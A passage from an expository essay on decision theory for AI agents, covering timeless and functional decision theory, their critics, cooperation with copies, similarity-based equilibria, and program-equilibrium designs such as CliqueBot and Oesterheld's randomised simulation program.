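An agent might have to choose between numbered actions, each worth its own number. After working out that action 7 is worth 7, it considers action 6. It knows that it always picks the most valuable action, so it reasons that if it picks action 6, action 6 must be worth at least 7. The inference is sound, but it contradicts action 6 being worth 6. The agent could make the same mistake against the matching predictor. After finding that cooperation is worth 1.8, it might reason that it would defect only if defecting were worth at least 1.8, when defecting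 is actually worth 1.2.

The solution comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for working out what would happen if a variable had a different value. You cut the variable off from whatever normally determines it, set its value by hand, and update only what depends on it. The parents of the logical node are the facts that determine the agent's decision, such as its code and preferences. Because the node is cut off from them, imagining defection can't change the agent's view of what defection is worth. The prediction and both moves depend on the node, so they change.

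The cut also prevents an infinite regress. If an agent had to predict its own output before choosing, it would have to run the calculation it was already in the middle of, and that calculation would contain the same step. Under the formula, the agent instead assumes an output and works out only what would follow from it.

CDT makes the same kind of cut one step further down, at the physical move, which separates the move from the logical node and leaves the prediction unchanged. The two theories differ on where to cut, and this is hard to settle by experiment. Yudkowsky suggests trying the other move once, out of curiosity. A TDT agent that tries defecting will get what it expected, an average of 1.2 points. A causal theorist replies that a fair test would use some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to determine the agent's move. In that test, forced defection earns 1 point more than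 forced cooperation, as CDT predicts. Each side's test changes exactly what that side thinks an agent controls. Yudkowsky accepts that all three theories are unfalsifiable in this respect, because they differ on the results of decisions that nobody made.

### Which processes run the same computation?

The 2010 paper on TDT leaves out parts needed to program it. Yudkowsky postponed the formal algorithm because he wanted to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of "ratifiability", roughly the requirement that an act still look best once you have decided on it. He gives only the core of the procedure, which is to find the output that leads to the best state of the world and return it.

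The formula also needs a diagram, and the agent has no general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by X", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has one fixed answer. Two agents can run the same algorithm on different inputs and get different outputs, so the theory needs a rule for when a difference in input matters. Suppose Mary and Norman both carry the gene, and each works out whether chewing gum is best for them. Yudkowsky treats their calculations as the same, since one becomes the other if you swap the names. He also argues that a predictor can study copies of an agent in rooms with blue walls to learn what it will do in a room with green walls, provided the agent doesn't know that the colour matters. These judgements are sensible, but he gives no rule for making them.

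In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky admits that the theory is incomplete where one computation depends on another, or where a program reasons about another without simulating it exactly. He still thinks it improves on CDT, whose supporters, in his view, take their account of what would have happened as given. The gap affects the agent's third test, cooperating with an equivalent agent that has different source code. Under TDT, the agent should cooperate if both programs run the same computation, but the theory provides no method for determining whether they do.

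A reader of the post, Wei Dai, came up with a game in which TDT does worse than CDT. You submit a program to a contest that already includes two TDT programs, which get to read your program's code. Two of the three then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which opponent they face. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 against 0. If you submit a CDT program, each TDT program reasons that cooperating will earn 5 against the other TDT program and 0 against yours, an average of 2.5, while defecting will earn 1. Both therefore cooperate, and your program defects and gets 6. A TDT program in its place would have got 5. (With the payoffs used elsewhere here, the TDT programs would expect 1 point from either move.)

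Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for opponents who respond only to what you decide. The programs in Dai's game instead respond to how your decision depends on theirs. He also suggested that these programs might do better by defecting whenever someone submits a CDT program, which would remove the reason for submitting one. That raises the problem of who gets to commit first, which he listed as open.

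### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) restates the idea for academic philosophers. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

The relation between the agent and the predictor is called "subjunctive dependence". Two systems are subjunctively dependent on the same function if both compute it. Ordinary causation is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, the written number depends on the calculator's output, because the scribe would have written something else if the output had been different. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

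The three theories then differ only in what the agent varies when it compares its options. Write V for the value of the outcome, E for its expected size, and "do" for the kind of cut described above. When the agent has observed nothing relevant, it picks the act a that maximises:

- EDT: E(V | Act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G) is the node in G for the output of the agent's own function. The function has to refer to itself, which it can do because a standard programming technique gives a program an accurate description of its own code.

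Yudkowsky and Soares also explain how the agent uses observations. A CDT agent updates its beliefs on what it sees and then considers its acts, whereas an FDT agent considers what its function should return when given that observation as input. The difference matters in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where a driver rescues the agent from the desert only if he predicts that it will pay him $100 once it is safely home. His decision to stop depended on what the function returns for the input "safe at home", so an FDT agent compares being home and $100 poorer with being left in the desert, and pays. Yudkowsky had already claimed the same result for TDT in 2009, arguing that the agent recomputes anything downstream of its decision, including events it has already observed.

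Suppose the matching predictor moves first, you see its move, and it cooperates if it expects you to cooperate in return. If it is right 90% of the time, an agent that cooperates when the predictor has cooperated and otherwise defects can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1, or 1.9 points. An agent that always defects can expect 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. FDT recommends cooperating after the predictor cooperates, even though defecting at that point would earn 3 points instead of 2. Updateless decision theory, the successor to TDT that Dai and Vladimir Nesov developed, also handles counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin and asks you to pay if you lose. If you had won, it would have rewarded you if it predicted that you would pay after losing.

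### Giving up a point that you could keep

Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. Suppose someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who predictably refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations in such cases "insane". He answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

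A commenter on Schwarz's blog replied that the case is impossible if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, because such a blackmailer would never blackmail an FDT agent. The commenter added that if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, the case is possible but rare, and FDT agents still do better on average. Schwarz said that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a fairer test is to put agents into a wide range of problems, however they got there, and compare the results. He adds that he can't prove his test is the right one.

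Another reply is that if you face blackmail, you can't be sure you are the real person rather than a version that exists only in the blackmailer's prediction. If you refuse, you are probably the predicted version, and your refusal protects the real one. Schwarz says he is certain that he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

In Schwarz's most unusual example, you know that having a child would make your life miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not having children were the right choice under FDT, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT you should have a child. The commenter answered that the story fails if you trace it back, since every ancestor would need a parent who had made the same sacrifice for the same reason. That objection works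 only if each generation is certain to reason as the last one did, and Schwarz had assumed only that this was likely. *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts the conclusion and lists having the child among the things a winning agent would do.

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* as a quick attempt to understand why academic decision theorists and people in the rationality community disagree. He allows that it may sometimes be best to be the type of agent that follows FDT, but as Gibbard and Harper argued about Newcomb's problem, that alone would not make following FDT rational.

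*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, distinguishes more sharply between decision theory, which it takes to be about which decisions are wise, and the question of how to program an AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that anyone can win an argument by choosing the definitions. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the debate has reached an impasse, with both sides holding on to their intuitions. It tries to get past this by treating the theory as being about commitment.

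The distinction makes these objections less serious for someone building an agent. Schwarz himself says that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider how its way of deciding will affect which problems it faces. He accepts that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours, though an engineer who expected someone to punish FDT agents would be wise not to build one.

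He would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin if it valued the twin's points as much as its own. But cooperation would then be its dominant strategy, so if it cared this much about every opponent, it would play exactly like CooperateBot and fail the tests against defectors and unconditional cooperators.

### Imagining an output that the computation does not give

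A more serious problem for a builder is that both TDT and FDT require the agent to reason about something impossible. If its program cooperates, then "this program defects" is false in the same way as "123 × 456 = 56,089". To compare its options, the agent still has to work out what would happen if the program defected. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and decision theorists also call the difficulty the problem of logical counterfactuals.

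Ordinary logic doesn't help here, because anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose there is a largest prime, they accept whatever they can derive from that, including contradictions, which is how they prove there isn't one. An agent that reasoned this way could prove that if it defected, the predictor would defect, but also that the predictor would cooperate, or that the agent would receive a million points.

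Yudkowsky defended the approach in 2010 by arguing that an agent doesn't know what it will decide until it has decided. All but one of the worlds it imagines are impossible, but it doesn't yet know which one is possible. He argues that a CDT agent's reasoning is harder to defend, because the agent imagines the same computation giving one output in its own head and another in the predictor's simulation, which it can see is impossible. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. He says that when causal theorists ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine a situation where your decision function tells you to take one box.

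Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They consider the problem technical, since mathematicians can reason about the twin prime conjecture being false without knowing whether it is. But an FDT agent may be in a worse position than those mathematicians. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent that understands their argument will be almost certain that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it still has to evaluate taking two.

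Yudkowsky and Soares also consider asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function, which is possible. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor examined the agent's actual function. The agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that the agent is the kind who chooses a certain act. Agents who choose the act and agents who don't could both exist, so this supposition is possible, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares insist on supposing a mathematical falsehood.

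Schwarz also objects that an agent that supposes a false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Its degrees of belief then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so they are no longer probabilities in the usual sense. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem James Joyce proved about CDT also supports FDT, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities. Schwarz also finds it unclear how much else the agent should suppose is different when it supposes a different output. For example, an agent that imagines defecting against a predictor who is right 90% of the time needs to know whether to imagine also defecting against one who is right 95% of the time. If it should imagine both, the advantages of an act in one problem may lead it to choose a different act in another.

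Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these problems by giving the agent the graph G in advance. If the graph correctly shows what depends on the function's output, the agent can cut and update as CDT does, without a theory of impossible worlds. They say that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. For the matching predictor, the description of the game specifies which arrows to draw and anyone can check the arithmetic, so Bentham's Bulldog goes too far in concluding that FDT is too underspecified to give any real recommendations. That criticism is closer to the truth for a program that receives only its opponent's source code and has to work out the arrows itself.

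## Replacing the predictor with a copy of the agent

The game's description includes the matching predictor's rule, so you know what it will do if you cooperate and what it will do if you defect. It includes no such rule for an ordinary opponent, which chooses a move for its own benefit and may be trying to work out your move at the same time. The easiest opponent of this kind to reason about is an exact copy of the agent, because the two make decisions in the same way.

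### From symmetry to superrationality

The argument for cooperating with a copy is older than TDT. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, gave a version of it in the 1960s. The game is the same for both players, so a move that is rational for one is rational for the other. Two rational players will therefore both cooperate or both defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so the rational move is to cooperate.

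A causal theorist can accept most of Rapoport's argument. If defecting is rational, two rational players both defect, and their moves match as he said they would. His last step is doubtful because it treats a player as choosing between two pairs of moves, when each player chooses only their own move.

Hofstadter's superrational player assumes that other superrational players will reach the same answer by the same reasoning, and so picks the answer that is best if everyone gives it. In 1983 Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends, each of whom sent him a single move to play against all the others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid $3 each and mutual defection paid $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and won $43 each, while the six who cooperated won $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would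 have won $57. The friends were clever and had all received the same letter, but they still made different choices.

Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality. Two exact copies with the same information run the same computation, so the diagram has one logical node with an arrow to each player's move. If the agent sets the node to "cooperate", both copies cooperate and the agent gets 2 points. If it sets the node to "defect", both defect and it gets 1. This fills the gap in Rapoport's argument, because the agent chooses the computation's output, and both moves follow from that output.

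A reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 post on TDT's unsolved problems objected that an agent allowed to reason from symmetry can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma without TDT. Yudkowsky replied that the agent's decision theory has to permit that reasoning, and that TDT does but CDT doesn't, because CDT holds the copy's move fixed.

Another reader pointed out that two players with the same strategy can still make different moves if the strategy involves chance. Suppose each copy independently cooperates with probability x. Each then scores 2x² + 3x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² on average, which simplifies to 1 + x. This is highest when x is 1, so the copies do best by always cooperating.

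Whether two copies do best by always cooperating depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a Prisoner's Dilemma "pure" if players who randomise independently cannot both do better than they would by always cooperating. When the payoffs are the same for both players, the game is pure if mutual cooperation gives each player at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. Here mutual cooperation gives 2 points and that average is 1.5. If a lone defector got 6 points instead of 3, the game would not be pure. Two copies randomising independently would then average about 2.33 points by cooperating two thirds of the time, compared with 2 points by always cooperating, and their moves would often differ.

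### The fallacy of the twins

The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins". *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* describes him as a leading defender of the view that each player should maximise their own payoff given the other's choice.

His objection has two parts. First, two rational players make the same choice only because each has separately picked the rational one. If you switched to the other move, you would no longer be choosing rationally, and a rational opponent would have no reason to switch with you. The players' choices match, but it doesn't follow that if one had chosen differently, the other would have too.

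Second, if twins could not choose differently from each other, they would not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They would face a single decision between 2 points and 1, and everyone agrees that 2 is better. In Binmore's view, the argument correctly analyzes the wrong game. Bermúdez raised a similar objection to Lewis.

A defender of TDT can accept the first part for players who have only their rationality in common. Two rational people may decide in quite different ways, so they need not be running the same computation, but exact copies are. A copy that imagines defecting alone is imagining a single computation with two different outputs, which is the mistake Yudkowsky finds in CDT's handling of Newcomb's problem.

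We can judge the second part by comparison with a game in which the players' final moves cannot differ. After both players have moved, a referee picks one of them at random and changes the other's move to match. Each player's move has an even chance of deciding both final moves, so cooperating earns half a point more on average than defecting, whatever the other player chose. Even a CDT agent cooperates in this game, because its move may cause the other player's move to change.

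Nothing like this happens between copies. If a fault in one machine flipped its move from "cooperate" to "defect" after it had decided, the other copy would still cooperate, and the faulty machine would get 3 points. All four outcomes are physically possible, and the game differs from an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma only in its players, not in its rules or payoffs.

Binmore could reply that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma choose independently by definition, so TDT's result is about a different game with the same payoff table. This distinction matters more for deciding whether game theory was wrong to recommend defection than for building an agent, which has to choose a move against its copy under either definition.

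### How alike the players have to be

Outside thought experiments, an agent can rarely be certain that it faces a copy. Suppose the other player is a copy with probability q, and otherwise chooses independently, cooperating with probability r. In Yudkowsky's diagrams, a "gating variable" can represent this uncertainty by determining whether the other player's move comes from the agent's own logical node or from some other process.

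- If you cooperate, you can expect 2q + 2r(1 − q) points.
- If you defect, you can expect q + (1 + 2r)(1 − q) points.

Cooperating instead of defecting gains you 1 point if the other player is a copy and loses you 1 point if it is not. If q is the probability that the other player is a copy, the expected gain from cooperating is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so you should cooperate when q is greater than one half. How often an independent player cooperates doesn't matter, because defecting earns you exactly 1 extra point whichever move that player makes.

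This threshold agrees with the earlier result that a matching predictor has to be right three quarters of the time. A player who chooses independently matches your move by luck half the time, averaged over your two possible moves. When q is one half, the moves match in half of all games because the other player is a copy and in another quarter by luck, which makes three quarters in total.

With other payoffs, r can matter. Hofstadter's prizes were $5, $3, $1 and nothing, so mutual cooperation paid each player $2 more than mutual defection. Against an independent player, defecting paid $2 more than cooperating if that player cooperated, and $1 more if that player defected. The threshold for q is one half if independent players always cooperate, and one third if they never do.

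It is hard to estimate q for human opponents. Many people who have studied the game learned that defecting is correct. Others cooperate because they think it is honourable. They make the same move as a TDT agent but for a different reason, and would probably still cooperate if the agent's reasoning led it to defect. They count as independent players, so their cooperation doesn't raise q. One reader of Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could prove two humans alike enough for the argument to work.

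The threshold also means that a TDT agent can fail the fourth test, which requires it never to cooperate with an opponent who defects against it. Suppose q is 0.6 and every opponent that isn't a copy defects. Cooperating then earns 1.2 points on average and defecting earns 1, so the agent cooperates, and in 40% of its games it gets nothing while its opponent gets 3. Cooperating is the best choice given what the agent knows, but it lets opponents exploit it. To pass the fourth test, the agent needs better information about who it is playing.

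### When players see only how similar they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study players who see a single number measuring how different they are from each other, instead of the opponent's whole program. They argue that full transparency is rare in practice and allows many equilibria, some bad for everyone. It is also awkward for machine learning, because at least one model would have to process a model at least as large as itself.

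In their model, two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Each policy receives a number measuring how different the two policies are, then chooses a move. The simplest policies cooperate if the number is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise. For two such policies, the number is the gap between their thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player.

For example, suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the number never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. If you lower your threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. You then defect 20% of the time, but your opponent also defects 10% of the time. With the payoffs used here, you gain 0.2 points from your own defections and lose 0.2 from your opponent's, so you are no better off. If cooperating gave the other player 3 points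 instead of 2, you would lose a net 0.1 points.

Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though only barely with the present payoffs. Any threshold from 0 to 1 is also an equilibrium if both players submit it, and the lower the threshold, the less they cooperate. At 0, two exact copies always defect against each other.

The type of noise also matters. With these payoffs and bell-shaped noise, both players must use the same threshold in equilibrium, and it can't be higher than the most common value of the noise. They therefore cooperate at most half the time and average at most 1.5 points each.

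The main theorem applies to any two-player game. If an outcome gives each player at least the payoff the other player could hold them to (1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma), then some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. A single number can therefore support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can. The measure used in the proof returns 0 if both players submit exactly the intended policies and 1 otherwise, and each policy punishes the other player when it receives a 1. This shows what is possible in principle, but a measure designed for one particular pair of policies is very different from an ordinary judgement of similarity.

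A tailored similarity measure can also support lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues show that more natural measures rule out lopsided outcomes among the best equilibria of games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. One requirement is that no pair of policies counts as more similar than two copies of the same policy. A player getting the worse deal could then do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's policy.

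They also used machine learning to train policies in more complicated games. When two randomly initialised policies took turns learning the best response to each other, they usually ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each policy to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against randomly generated policies, the pairs then found equilibria with partial cooperation.

None of this requires TDT. A person who follows CDT can have a good reason to submit a cooperative policy, because the policy they submit causally affects the number their opponent's policy receives. But someone has to supply a number that both sides can trust. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator, or agents that can see they came from the same code base.

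### Conditions that refer to each other

So far the agent has cooperated with its copy without having to check whether the copy's cooperation is conditional. Yet the fifth test requires the agent to defect against CooperateBot, so it cannot cooperate with every player it expects to cooperate. Yudkowsky described in 2009 what happens when two agents both try to be this selective. Call them A and B. A's rule might begin simply and become more complicated:

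1. A cooperates if B will cooperate.
2. A cooperates only if B will cooperate if and only if A does.
3. A cooperates only if B will cooperate if and only if (A will cooperate if and only if B does).

Under the first rule, A cooperates with CooperateBot and gives up a point it could have gained by defecting. The second rule fixes this, because CooperateBot would cooperate whatever A did, while a matching predictor would not. But suppose B also follows the second rule. B then cooperates only if A's cooperation depends on B's, and would defect if A were going to cooperate unconditionally. B's move therefore doesn't depend on A's move alone, and A needs the third rule to describe B correctly. If B also follows the third rule, A needs a fourth, and so on without end.

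Nigel Howard avoided the regress by arranging such strategies in levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he was probably the first to study them systematically. At the bottom level, each player picks a move. At the next level, B can choose among four rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate A, or do the opposite of A. One level above that, A can choose among 16 rules, each of which assigns a move to each of B's four rules. If B can then respond to each of those 16, B has 65,536 rules to choose from.

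When only B can use a conditional rule, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. If A cooperates, an imitating B gets 2 points but could get 3 by always defecting, so the matching predictor has to be committed to its rule. Once A can respond to B's rule, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. Suppose A cooperates if B imitates and defects against the other three rules. B gets 2 points by imitating, 1 by always defecting, and 0 by always cooperating or by doing the opposite of A. A has no reason to change either, since cooperating with an imitator earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

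A's rule in this equilibrium amounts to Danielson's reciprocal cooperation, which passes the fifth test. But the equilibrium requires the players to take different roles, and Howard's scheme doesn't settle which player imitates and which reciprocates. Two copies cannot divide the roles between them. If both try to reciprocate, each has responses to only four simple rules, and the other player's rule is not one of them.

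### How far symmetry goes

Yudkowsky avoids the regress by appealing to symmetry. A and its copy would reach the same result whatever conditions they had to work through, so A only needs to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. He argues that an agent can rely on a proof that two computations have the same output even if nobody has resolved the regress inside them.

The copy also meets the condition in the second rule, because it would defect if the agent's computation returned "defect". CooperateBot would cooperate regardless, so the agent can cooperate with its copy and still defect against CooperateBot.

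The program has to check whether its opponent is a copy before it works through the opponent's conditions. Symmetry guarantees that two copies return the same output, provided they return one. If both start by working through each other's conditions, neither will ever make a move.

TDT as Yudkowsky stated it applies when the other player's move is a function of one thing, the agent's own move. There are only four such functions, and the agent can easily choose the best response to each:

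| Opponent | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching predictor or exact copy | Cooperates (2) | Defects (1) | Cooperate |
| CooperateBot | Cooperates (2) | Cooperates (3) | Defect |
| DefectBot | Defects (0) | Defects (1) | Defect |
| Player who does the opposite | Defects (0) | Cooperates (3) | Defect |

The numbers in brackets are the agent's points. The agent learns which row applies from the description of the game when it plays the matching predictor, and from symmetry when it plays a copy.

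Another selective agent with a different design fits none of these rows. It may cooperate with an agent that cooperates conditionally and defect against one that cooperates unconditionally, even though both make the same move. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to resolve the regress in general, and was especially unsure about games where many players have different options and no player's choice mirrors another's. Barasz and colleagues later used Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to avoid the regress for programs that can read each other's code.

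## Recognising a copy by comparing or simulating its code

A program that can read its opponent's source code can check whether it faces a copy by comparing that code with its own. It can also run the opponent's code to see which move it outputs. Both methods can produce mutual cooperation in a single game without a theory of what would happen if a computation had a different output.

### CliqueBot

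CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 (not the Nigel Howard who arranged conditional strategies in levels) first showed that such a program makes cooperation possible. Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later arrived at the same program. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a "clique" of programs identical to itself.

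CliqueBot needs its own code to make the comparison, but no program can simply include a complete copy of itself, because the program would then have to be longer than the copy. It can instead include instructions for rebuilding its code. The following English instruction uses the same trick:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

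If you carry this out, you print the whole instruction again, word for word, because you use the quoted text twice, once as an instruction and once as a quotation. CliqueBot stores part of its code as text, uses that text in both ways to rebuild its entire program, and then compares the result with the opponent's code.

Programmers call a program that reproduces its own code a quine. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that programs can refer to their own code in this way, and the diagonal lemma does the same for formulas of arithmetic. The rules of the game can also give each program its own code as an input, so that programmers don't have to build in the self-reference. Oesterheld notes that his results are the same either way.

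### Program equilibrium

If you and your opponent both submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate and you get 2 points. If you submit anything else, your opponent's CliqueBot defects and you get at most 1. Two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium, which is a set of programs that can read one another, where no player gains by submitting a different one.

This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. It meets Binmore's standard of rationality and doesn't rely on the argument from symmetry that he rejects. Causal decision theorists can have good reason to submit CliqueBot or a similarity-based policy. In the 1980s, Binmore considered players who exchange their code, but Barasz and colleagues note that he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

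In 2004 Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program games, a result about which payoffs players can get in equilibrium. Programs that compare code can support any payoffs the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1 point.

For example, player A might cooperate 60% of the time while player B always cooperates, which gives A 2.4 points on average and B 1.2. To enforce this deal, both players submit a program that contains instructions for each role and follows them only if their code matches. If B submits a program that cooperates less often, the code no longer matches, so A's program always defects and B gets at most 1 point. B therefore does better by accepting the unequal deal. The same method works as long as A cooperates at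 least half the time. It cannot make B cooperate if A always defects, because B would get 0 and could get 1 by defecting.

Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, with 1 point each. The theorem shows that many outcomes are possible, but it gives the players no way to choose among them. If two players choose different outcomes, their codes don't match and both programs defect.

### One renamed variable

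CliqueBot compares text and defects if it finds any difference, so two players who both want mutual cooperation can still fail to get it. If two programmers write CliqueBot separately and one names a variable "opponent" while the other names it "other", their programs defect against each other and each player gets 1 point instead of 2.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives two more examples. One programmer might leave an extra space, or might write "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if the programs are equal, cooperate, else defect". A reader can see that these two versions follow the same rule, but Filan points out that they behave differently because each cooperates with a different program.

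Players can agree on an exact text if they talk beforehand, but they may have no chance to do so if they write their programs at different times or for more complicated games. Barasz and colleagues liken a population of programs that cooperate only with exact copies to a war between cliques.

A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it, and CliqueBot would still defect against all the rest. Making the comparison less strict is also risky. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

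CliqueBot passes three of the five tests. It cooperates with an exact copy, never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and defects against CooperateBot. It fails the other two because it defects against a matching predictor and against an equivalent agent with different code.

### Running the opponent's code

If only the opponent's behaviour matters, a program can ignore how the opponent's code is written. The obvious way is to run that code with the program's own code as input and copy the resulting move. Such a program implements a matching predictor, and it finishes quickly against CooperateBot and DefectBot.

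The method fails when both players use it. Program A starts by running program B. The simulated B starts by running A, the simulated A starts by running B, and so on. Each simulation waits for the one inside it, so none ever returns a move. A faster computer would not help, because every simulation of A receives the same input as the original and takes the same first step.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gets out of this loop by adding a random choice. His program works as follows:

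1. With a small probability e, cooperate without running the opponent's code.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's code against this program and make the same move.

When two copies of this program meet, each level of simulation has a probability e of ending the chain. The probability that the chain continues beyond n levels is (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so both programs halt with probability 1. Counting the original program as the first level, a chain has 1/e levels on average. If e is 0.05, the average is 20 levels, and about 0.6% of chains go beyond 100.

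A chain can end only when some program cooperates outright. Each program above it in turn repeats that move, so the two copies always cooperate, even though the length of each chain is random.

The players don't need the same code or the same value of e. Oesterheld shows that one of them can even set e to zero, because the other's random exits are enough to end the loop. The program can therefore cooperate with the matching predictor described above, which simulates without random exits.

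### What the random exit costs

Against DefectBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e and gets 0 points, and otherwise defects and gets 1. It averages 1 − e points, which is e fewer than it would get by always defecting. DefectBot averages 3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e points.

If e is too large, defecting against the program becomes profitable. Suppose you face it with a program that defects with probability d. Your opponent's program cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise copies a simulated run of yours, so it defects with probability (1 − e)d. Compared with mutual cooperation, you gain 1 point each time you defect, or d on average, and lose 2 points each time your opponent does, or 2(1 − e)d on average. Your average score is:

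2 + d − 2(1 − e)d = 2 − (1 − 2e)d

Any defection lowers your score if e is less than 1/2, leaves it unchanged if e is exactly 1/2, and raises it if e is greater. Two copies of the program are therefore in equilibrium when e is above zero and at most 1/2. With Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the upper limit is 2/3.

| e | Average levels against a copy | Program's score against DefectBot | DefectBot's score |
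|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

A smaller e reduces the loss to defectors but makes the program slower. Filan finds the long chains wasteful, since two copies pass control back and forth without producing any new information. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a compiler could detect that each level only passes on the move from the level below, and then return "cooperate" without running the chain.

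Oesterheld compares his program to Tit for Tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournament. Cooperating outright corresponds to Tit for Tat's first move, and copying a simulated move corresponds to its later ones. Against a constant defector, Tit for Tat loses 1 point in the first round and nothing later. Averaged over 1/e rounds, the loss is e points per round, the same as the program's average loss against DefectBot.

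Other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way, provided they respond only to the opponent's last move. Oesterheld proves that the programs keep properties of the original strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. The method doesn't work for a strategy that also depends on the player's own last move, such as one that repeats that move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected.

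### How the two programs do on the five tests

The table compares the average scores of the two programs with those of the intended agent.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | Oesterheld's program | Intended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching predictor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equivalent with different code | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 − e | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Oesterheld's program passes the first three tests. It narrowly fails the fourth, because with probability e it cooperates with an opponent that defects. The builder can make e as small as they like but not zero, since two copies would then never halt.

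The program also fails the fifth test. It always cooperates with CooperateBot, because it copies the move CooperateBot makes in the simulation. It never checks whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected, so it treats CooperateBot the same way as a matching predictor.

Simulation has a practical advantage when the opponent is a large neural network, because a program can run code that nobody can analyse. Oesterheld also shows that his program cooperates with FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. CliqueBot defects against both Oesterheld's program and FairBot.

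Researchers call programs like Oesterheld's "robust" because small changes in an opponent's code don't affect how these programs play against it. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition, which surprised a game theorist who saw his work at a conference.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

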